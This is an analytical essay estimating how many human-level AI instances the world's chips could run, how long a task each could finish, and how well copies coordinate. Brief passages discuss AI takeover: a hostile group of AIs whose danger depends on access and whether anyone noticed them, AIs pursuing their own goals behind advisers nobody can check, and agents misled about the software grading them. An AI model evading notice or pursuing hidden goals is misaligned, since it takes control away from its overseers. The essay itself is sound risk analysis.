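The estimates so far assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation per task as a model like GPT-5. In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord and researchers at Epoch disagreed about whether more capable models need more computation for each task. If they do, the AI population could be much smaller than these estimates. For example, if an AI needed ten times as much computation per day of work, the same chips could run 22 million workers instead of 220 million.

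There is good evidence that the cost of a given level of ability falls fast. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. Some of that fall may come from competition rather than efficiency, but even the low end is much faster than the growth in chips.

The price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the best model rises. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. By the following spring, Kimi K2.6 had similar abilities and cost $4, while OpenAI's newer and more capable GPT-5.5 cost about $30. The price per token had therefore fallen by more than half for GPT-5's level of ability but tripled for OpenAI's best model, so people can reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is getting cheaper. These prices don't directly measure computation, and a more capable model may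 need fewer tokens to finish a task, or more if it thinks for longer.

Both trends matter for a claim about human-level AI, but at different times. The cost of running the best model determines how many instances can run when human-level AI first arrives, and that number could be small. After that, the number depends on how fast the price of human-level ability falls. If it fell tenfold a year, an AI that was ten times too expensive at first would become affordable in about a year. High running costs would then delay a large population of instances but not prevent it, unless efficiency stopped improving.

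Hardware may also be improving faster for running AI agents than H100 equivalents suggest. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's series finds that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while overall computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Running agents depends on memory and on how quickly chips communicate, and H100 equivalents measure neither.

### Chips, electricity and money

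Four more doublings would require sixteen times as many H100 equivalents as the world had in January 2026. The chips it had then could together draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Including the servers and buildings around them roughly doubles this, to 20 gigawatts.

New chips use less electricity for the same amount of computation. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its power capacity went from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. If the world's chips improved at the same rate, sixteen times as many H100 equivalents would need about nine times as much power, or 180 gigawatts, which is about 36 times what New York City uses. This doesn't seem physically impossible, but it would require building a great many power stations and connecting them to the grid within a few years.

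Doubling the number of chips four times in three years would also be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, and the biggest cloud companies were increasing their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate for another three years, it would reach about $4.9 trillion a year, or 4% of current world output. Epoch AI argues that if the leading labs run out of other companies' capacity to take over, they could keep quadrupling their own only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. That might happen if AI's earnings paid for more chips, but it would be circular to assume it here. If spending stayed flat, the number of chips would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, and four doublings would take much longer than three years.

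Chip factories also limit how many instances could run. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Human-level AI would have to compete for chips with the other uses people keep finding for them. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, although it stresses that its evidence on demand is indirect. Shortages would push up prices, and the owners of AI chips would presumably use them for whatever paid best. Running a human-level AI that could do a lawyer's work would easily pay better than running a chatbot that writes birthday poems. Its advantage might be smaller over an AI that was already doing some of the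 lawyer's work for a tenth of the price.

### How much the number matters

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that the argument for AI takeover doesn't depend on very large numbers. This seems right for takeover. The leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total, so even 7 million digital workers would vastly outnumber the people working on the most advanced models. The size of a hostile group of AIs, whether 7 million or 700 million, might matter less than what they had access to and whether anyone noticed them.

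The number of instances matters much more for economic dominance, because the AIs have to produce or direct a great deal of output. To reach 20% of world output, or about $24 trillion a year, 7 million digital workers would each have to account for $3.4 million. With 220 million workers, each would have to account for about $110,000, close to what a skilled professional earns in a rich country. With 600 million, the amount falls to $40,000, not far above the $33,000 that the average human worker produces now. A single owner with 75 million would need $320,000 from each.

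## What human-level ability allows and where it falls short

At the $33,000 a year that an average human worker produces, it would take roughly 730 million digital workers to reach 20% of world output. If each produced ten times as much, as some highly paid professionals do, 73 million would be enough. (Both figures assume that the price of the work doesn't fall as more workers arrive.)

How well extra workers can make up for lower ability depends on the work. In this arithmetic, one excellent worker equals ten ordinary ones. That is roughly right for processing insurance claims but wrong for proving a difficult theorem, since ten people who can't prove it may be no more use than one.

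### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways in which a system could far outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields, according to *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

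A huge population of human-level AIs could be a collective superintelligence even if none of them were cleverer than a person. But speed would usually be more useful than numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also need tasks they can split up, and they lose time communicating. Their main advantage is that their members may know different things, which is less true of copies of one model.

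| Ability of each instance | What large numbers could do | Where more instances stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker | Routine office work, customer service, simple programming | Problems that no average worker can solve |
| Top professional | Science, engineering, law, trading | Work that has to wait for experiments, data or permission |
| Beyond any person | All of this, plus discoveries that people couldn't make | The same waits, and events that nobody can predict |

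Adding more people may achieve less than expected, even when they are top professionals. A commenter on the reading guide counted significant advances in science and technology using four lists, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances barely changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of their colleagues' work.

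Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) said that each experiment in the field was much harder than the last, and asked whether science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems very unlikely, so the extra scientists must be achieving something. Lists of great advances probably miss a lot of progress, since only a few advances can rank near the top. Still, both explanations predict that a hundred times as many researchers would produce much less than a hundred times as many important discoveries.

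### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of a large AI population, in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, combines speed, numbers and quality. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of instances on the hardware used to train it, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he assumes, for the sake of argument, a population of 50 million that takes ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes.

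The AI in Amodei's scenario is well above human level, so the scenario assumes considerably more than Karnofsky's does. Even so, Amodei doesn't expect almost instant progress. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to argue that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

Amodei thinks the speed of the outside world is one such limit, because cells grow and animals age at their own pace. Sometimes the necessary data doesn't exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow until prediction fails, and even a much better computer can predict only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits also slow things down, as the rules for clinical trials do. The laws of physics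 set a minimum amount of energy for a computation.

The first of these limits is easy to quantify. Suppose a research project consists of half thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.505$$

of the original time, so the project would go about twice as fast. To do better, the AI would have to find a way to need fewer experiments or run several at once.

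Amodei expects AI to find ways around research bottlenecks over time. He thinks having many more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, partly because people could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This delay is some evidence that a lack of ideas held back progress, but it doesn't show that the thousandth extra genius would be as useful as the first. Amodei himself expects diminishing returns.

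### Whether cleverness wins in the long run

Running an empire takes a different kind of ability from designing a gene editor. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence brings limited returns in long-term strategy.

They accept that AI may far surpass people at tasks with quick feedback, such as writing code or finding security flaws. But the results of a plan that takes decades depend on elections, wars, inventions and other people's reactions, which are very hard to forecast however clever the planner is. They also point out that most people who run large companies and countries are not the cleverest people around. People could keep the long-term decisions for themselves and use AI for the short-term tasks. An AI with long-term goals of its own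 would then compete against people who also had AI tools, and it would have no overwhelming advantage over them.

Amodei's point about chaotic systems supports the claim about prediction. The evidence from leaders is weaker, because leaders need ambition, contacts and luck as well as intelligence, and differences between human leaders are little evidence of what a mind far outside the human range could do. Good strategists also don't rely on forecasts alone. A strategist who notices within a minute that events are going against a plan, and can reassign a million workers within hours, has less need to predict those events.

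Even if humans formally set the strategy, a president whose advisers are all AIs, and who can't check their advice, has fairly little control over the final decision. This matters much more if the AIs pursue goals of their own than if they reliably serve the president.

Barak and Edelman's argument is mostly about the returns to quality. If it is right, it weakens the case for fearing a single brilliant schemer much more than the case for fearing large numbers, because many competent workers can produce a great deal even if none of them is a master strategist.

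### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how much one instance can do without help. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time skilled people needed for the same tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take skilled people, not how long the model works, and the model is expected to fail about half of the tasks of that length.

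The last measurement of much use from METR's older set of tasks is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tested in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable, because finding a model's 50% point requires tasks that it fails about half the time, and the set has too few tasks long enough for that. METR published an updated version on 20 November that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

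A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent gains.

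A more serious worry is that real jobs are messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from data published by Google and OpenAI that AI succeeds 80% of the time on the companies' own research tasks only when they are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

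Part of the gap arises because METR measured how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the relevant code might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Using an 80% success rate may also make the gap look larger, since an agent that sometimes misunderstands its instructions will fail a fair number of tasks regardless of their length.

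Agents can handle longer tasks if a 50% success rate is enough. In October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's real research tasks, still well short of 16 hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

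### A model of failure

Ord has proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake during each minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would take. If $h$ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P = 0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. It would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less, roughly a seventieth of the horizon.

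Ord found that this model could explain the declining success rates in his data. But in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says a later analysis by Gus Hamilton shows "pretty convincingly" that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of 99% horizons differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and Ord adds that the data barely constrain these estimates.

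OpenAI's numbers also fit a falling failure rate better than a constant one. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long as tasks of two to four hours, so Ord's formula predicts that their success rate is the square of the shorter tasks' rate. For October, it predicts $0.46^2$, or 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, it predicts 5%, but the actual rate was 13%.

There are at least three possible reasons. An agent that gets through the first few hours may have understood the problem, which would make it less likely to fail later. The tasks may differ a lot, with some easy for AI at any length and others out of reach. Researchers may also be choosing their longer requests more carefully. All three would produce similar averages, but they have very different consequences for anyone who plans to make up for failures by running more copies.

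### Trading numbers for ability

Imagine giving an AI with a 16-hour horizon a task that takes a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Under Ord's model its chance of success is $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand. To have an even chance of at least one success, the owner would need $n$ independent tries, where

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^n = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 710.$$

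A falling failure rate greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, the figure Naam gives, the fitted curve is $P = 0.5^{(t/h)^{0.82}}$. This is only a rough illustration because the 16 hours is a lower bound. The table shows how many tries are needed for an even chance of success under each curve.

| Task length for a person | Tries at a constant failure rate | Tries at a falling failure rate |
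|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3 | 2 |
| 80 hours | 22 | 9 |
| 160 hours | 710 | 70 |
| 320 hours | 730,000 | 2,200 |
| 480 hours | 740 million | 55,000 |

If the failure rate were constant, an even chance of completing one three-month job would require more than about 600 million tries. That is roughly the number of digital workers that all the world's chips might have supported in autumn 2026. If the failure rate fell, 55,000 tries would be enough. That many tries would be wasteful for an ordinary job but worthwhile for a cure for cancer.

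Running all 710 tries to the end would take 57 working years, for an even chance of finishing one month's work. If each try stopped as soon as it went wrong, the average try would last about 23 hours and the total would be about 8 working years.

This depends on recognising the successful try. A computer can do that for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, but with a business strategy the owner would have 710 plausible-looking documents and no quick way to tell which one was right.

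The tries also have to fail independently. Instances of one model share the same weights, so they often share blind spots. A success rate of one in a thousand could mean that every task has a small chance of success on each try. It could also mean that the AI always completes one task in a thousand and never the others, in which case 710 tries at the same task are no better than one. Differences between tasks are one possible explanation for OpenAI's figures, so the right-hand column of the table could be much too optimistic.

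Checking work along the way helps far more than adding copies. Suppose the owner can split the 160-hour task into ten 16-hour stages and reliably check each one. Each stage then takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes only about 320 hours of work. Having good checks is therefore at least as important as having many copies.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement, and AI did much worse on them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

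One would expect this pattern from how developers train current models. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Ord therefore thinks benchmark progress has become less representative of progress on everything else.

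Research projects combine both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. But using more agents with the same weakness would have produced more papers that the authors would reject, and more work for reviewers.

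### When AI does the AI research

One kind of work, AI research, could remove these limits. In Karnofsky's scenario, the instances do research that lets the same chips run more copies. Instances doing such research can also improve the next model, which makes every copy more capable, so they do better research.

Bostrom describes the speed of this loop as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort and skill applied}}{\text{difficulty of further improvement}}.$$

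*Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide, describes Bostrom's argument for a rapid takeoff. Once AI reaches human level, more effort goes into AI research, while the difficulty of improving AI stays about the same or falls. The AI soon reaches a "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Each improvement then increases the effort available for the next, so the human-level stage might last only minutes to years. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about the argument, which assumes that difficulty won't rise much.

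A toy example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose AI researchers double their own effectiveness in a year, and each further doubling takes the same amount of research. The second doubling then takes six months, the third takes three, and an unlimited number would fit into two years. In reality, something else would run short first. But if each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes a year and progress never accelerates.

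*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's total rivals the human one, combined effort would grow very quickly, enough, the paper argues, to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. It expects much faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

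By the autumn of 2026 the loop had clearly started, though people were still a large part of it. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research by then, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures are somewhat suspect. The median OpenAI researcher said that keeping AI coding agents for three months would be worth giving up 40% of the team's staff.

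The overall pace rose by much less than these figures might suggest. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. The central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. METR's later estimate of about two is broadly consistent with this, since its range was wide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

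Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains for themselves. Those using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But suppose they were accurate for the work that people had in mind. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the research process by 12 times and leaves the rest alone, a doubling overall means

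$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad f \approx 0.55.$$

If AI did this 55% of the work instantly, the overall speed would then rise only from 2 to 2.2 times. Any further speedup would have to come mainly from AI taking over the other 45%, which presumably includes choosing research directions, waiting for experiments and making decisions with colleagues.

Economists and METR also disagree about what caused the acceleration so far. METR attributes most of it to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right if the money went on staff, data or experiments, but they can't both account for most of the acceleration. Outsiders have no good way to settle this unless Anthropic publishes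 the evidence it redacted.

Amodei's view seems to have shifted. In 2024 he expected AI that builds better AI to matter less than people might imagine, because of diminishing returns to intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next one autonomously. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

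If the loop keeps accelerating, there may never be as many merely human-level AIs as human workers. At recent rates of growth in chips, and with no improvement in efficiency, reaching that number would take two to three years from January 2026. If the human-level stage began near the end of that period and lasted only a few months, the AI population would have little time to grow before its members became much more capable than people. If AI research instead gets harder as quickly as AI gets better at it, the stage could last for many years, and the number of AIs would matter about as much as Karnofsky assumes.

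## How well copies work together

A hundred million instances could work as separate assistants or as one organisation, depending on how well they coordinate, which is the factor $c$ in the formula $L = N \times a \times c$. To isolate coordination, suppose for now that all the instances have the same goal. People who share a goal still duplicate each other's work, misread each other's notes and wait for each other to finish, and AIs can do the same.

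### Why human firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Larger firms can divide work more finely, which lets people get better at narrower jobs. But each new employee is one more person for colleagues to keep informed. A team of six contains 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 contains 190.

*Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by the Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg, gives three reasons why human organisations become less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory, so a manager can follow only so much of what subordinates are doing. Much of what workers know is hard to put into words, so some of it is lost whenever one person hands a job to another. Employees also have their own careers to consider, so their interests may differ from the firm's, and these differences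 can do more damage in a larger firm.

None of this sets a fixed limit on an organisation's size, since the world's largest private employer has 2.1 million staff. Very large organisations mostly cope by arranging work so that people rarely need to know what others are doing. For example, a supermarket doesn't have to consult the one in the next town about its bread order.

### The case that copies escape these limits

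Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of a single AI with the same values could believe what they told each other, and so would avoid the inefficiencies that come from conflicting values. People with different values often can't rely on each other for honest information. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each customer slightly less than the most that customer would pay, but customers have a reason to understate that amount. The monopolist therefore sets a price that drives some of them away, even though both sides could have gained from a sale. Similarly, the head of a department may exaggerate how much money it needs.

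Bostrom made much the same argument in *Superintelligence*. He added that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would keep secrets more easily, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, reviewing every change to its code and handling every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. The copies could exchange the numbers that represent their thoughts inside the model without turning them into words, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. A firm could also copy a team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Patel said he was only 25% sure this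 roughly described how such firms would work.

Shared values wouldn't solve every coordination problem. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, said that the trouble at the large companies where he had worked was that the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he disagreed with the company's goals. Explaining the full plan to everyone might take more effort than it was worth, even if everyone wanted it to succeed.

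Dai replied that a firm with this problem could run its divisions almost as separate companies, an idea he took from the economist Robin Hanson. The chief executive would step in only in the rare cases where divisions gained from acting together. This seems right, and it means that one owner could control a vast AI workforce without most of it coordinating. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests cause significantly more waste than other coordination problems. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly.

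AIs also have limited attention. Suppose each of 1,000 instances writes an update of 1,000 tokens every day and reads everyone else's. Each would read about a million tokens a day. By the conversion based on METR's tests, an AI uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a full day of human work. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, so this might be tolerable. With 100,000 instances, though, each would have to read 100 million tokens a day. They would need to rely on summaries, as people do, and summaries leave things out. Exchanging internal numbers might let each message carry more information, but the recipient would still have to process it.

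### Competence, coordination and firm size

Imas and colleagues built a model that separates two ways AI could improve. Greater competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination changes how much output per worker rises or falls as the firm grows.

In their main example, a firm has $m$ workers, who can be people, AI copies or both. If $a$ is the firm's competence and $y$ its workers' average ability to coordinate, output per worker is

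$$\frac{F}{m} = a \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y-1}.$$

The middle term represents the gains from dividing up work, which grow quickly at first and then level off just below 5.8. The last term combines what workers gain from building on colleagues' output with what they lose by spreading their attention across more colleagues. If $y$ is below 1, the losses are greater and this term shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker rises to a peak and then falls.

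Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-y}{1+m}, \quad \text{so} \quad m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1.$$

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best firm size, $m^*$, so if every worker became ten times as competent, each firm would produce ten times as much but the best size would stay the same. The table covers three levels of coordination. The example assumes the lowest, 0.75, for ordinary human specialists. The last column shows what would happen if an owner put a hundred million copies into a single firm anyway.

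| Coordination ($y$) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if $a = 1$ | Output per worker in one firm of 100 million, relative to the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.96 | 43 | 4.8 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 88% |

Going from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times as large but only about doubles what each worker produces, because most of the gains from dividing up work come early.

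Poor coordination also limits the size of each team more than the total number of copies an owner can put to work. If $c$ is 0.75, an owner with a hundred million copies could run about 17 million separate teams of six and lose nothing. That would work well for tutoring, bookkeeping or drafting contracts, which small teams can do independently, but much less well for designing a new kind of power station or fighting a war. So $c$ depends on the work, and for the same population of AIs it could be close to 1 on some work and close to 0 on other work.

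If $y$ exceeds 1, which Imas and colleagues call being "supercooperative", each additional worker makes the others more productive on balance, so a larger firm always has lower costs per unit. Even at $y = 1.05$, a firm of a million copies would produce about 41% more per copy than a firm of a thousand. Customers who can choose will buy from the cheaper firm, so in a large enough market a single AI firm would produce almost all of the output. If $y$ is below 1, a growing market fills up with more firms of about the same size, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero.

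An improvement from 0.99 to 1.01 might be too small for any benchmark to detect, but it would raise the best firm size from 174 to infinity.

Human firms can survive in small markets even then. In the example, customers in the niche market want at most 200 units, even at a price of zero. A giant firm would run out of customers before its size gave it much of an advantage, so firms of people, and mixed firms of people and AIs, keep operating there. Some human coordinators lose their jobs to AIs, but all the coders and writers stay employed. If AI coordination kept improving, AI firms could eventually shrink too, since fewer copies could meet all the demand.

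These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Imas and colleagues repeatedly say that they aren't forecasts. They admit that the formula is a bit ad hoc, and the 1.75 in it is not a measured value. Doubling it would raise the best size at $y = 0.75$ from 6 to 13. They also expect regulation, rival AI providers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to stop a single firm from taking over in practice.

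Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for economic dominance. The first is that firms can rent as many copies as they like at a fixed price, whereas real firms would compete for a limited number of chips. The second is that every firm breaks even, including the giant one, because a rival could replace it if it charged more than its costs. Such a firm could produce 20% of world output and still have almost no money to spend as it pleased. The second assumption seems unrealistic when larger firms always have lower unit costs, because a newcomer would have to start out enormous to compete, so a real giant would probably make large profits.

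### Varied people and identical copies

A group of people can outperform even an AI that is better than every individual worker. Imas and colleagues call the group's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer has the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either skill is weak. For a coder working alone it is

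$$\frac{2}{1/9 + 1/1} = 1.8,$$

and for a writer it is the same. But a firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. Now imagine an AI that scores 4 on both. It is more than twice as competent as any of these people, but a thousand copies of it still average 4. At the same level of coordination and the same cost per worker, the human team produces 25% more.

The example gives people unusually uneven skills, and the advantage disappears once the AI scores above 5 on both skills. The model also allows only one type of AI, whereas a real owner could combine AIs from different companies or train specialised versions of one AI. Dai expects copies of an AI to be able to specialise in different areas while probably keeping the same values, and Patel's idea of copying whole teams would preserve a mix of skills. The mosaic argument is therefore a good reason not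 to staff an economy with copies of one unmodified AI, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep up with AI in general.

Varied groups also make more varied mistakes. Imas and colleagues cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that teams of diverse problem solvers can outperform teams of the best individuals, if those individuals share blind spots.

Suppose 101 copies of one model each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

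Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If $n$ instances each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, this never exceeds five, even with a billion instances. More copies would still get more work done, but they would be of little use for checking one another's work. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many agents worked from false beliefs that they shared about the software grading them.

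### What happens when agents work in teams

Experiments with current AI agents mostly find that teams help when a job splits into separate parts and hurt when each step depends on the one before.

The clearest evidence comes from *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 180 configurations of agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four benchmarks covering financial analysis, web browsing, planning and the use of software tools. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and combined their results at the end. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and assembled the answers. In the third, the agents talked directly to each other. The fourth had both a central agent and direct conversation.

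On the financial benchmark, where different agents could look at revenue, costs and market comparisons at the same time, teams with a central agent did 81% better than a single agent. On the planning benchmark, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because communication broke up the chain of reasoning and used effort the agents needed for the task. Teams also struggled more on tasks that required more software tools.

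Errors also spread through teams. By the researchers' measure, agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in teams with a central agent, which could catch some mistakes before passing results on. But the central agent has to read everyone's work, so limited attention is again a problem.

Teams often use more computing power than single agents, so comparisons between them are misleading. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, a product in which several instances of Anthropic's Claude investigate a question together. It scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

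Researchers at Stanford removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same amount of computing power, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. They tried four models and five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. The single agent was almost always the best option or tied for best. According to the researchers, this is because each handoff risks losing information, while a single agent keeps everything in one train of thought.

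Structured teams did beat single agents at picking out what mattered when the researchers badly corrupted the input text. Teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. Both findings suggest that teams are useful when one agent can't keep track of everything, which could be common in long, messy real jobs. The study covered only text-based reasoning, so it doesn't show how teams compare at work such as running a business or operating a computer.

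Competitive programming shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares an AI that repeatedly checks and revises one solution with an AI that writes many solutions separately. Revising did better at every budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 with 160,000 tokens, for example. But the gains from revising eventually levelled off, and the best results came from running up to 16 attempts in parallel, each with 16 rounds of revision, so an owner with plenty of chips would do both.

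According to Imas and colleagues, Ord estimated in *Swarm scaling* (2026) that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, and found that adding agents gives roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. On these figures, a team of a hundred agents would produce 9 to 23 times as much as one agent. If the pattern held for a million agents, which is a huge extrapolation, they would produce only 760 to 12,000 times as much as one.

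Ord's exponent plays the same role as $y$ in the firm-size model. Putting his range into the formula gives an optimal team size of two to five agents. The exact sizes mean little, because the 1.75 is arbitrary, but an exponent of 0.68 is well below the threshold of 1.

High failure rates support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the comparisons above. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and co-authors in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost context in handoffs or didn't check results properly. A failure rate alone doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better, and the models are now old.

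Imas and colleagues think firms should get smaller because today's AIs are highly competent but coordinate poorly. They cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups. However, that figure counts only people, while firm size in their model also includes AI copies, so a company with 30 employees and a thousand AI agents wouldn't count as small.

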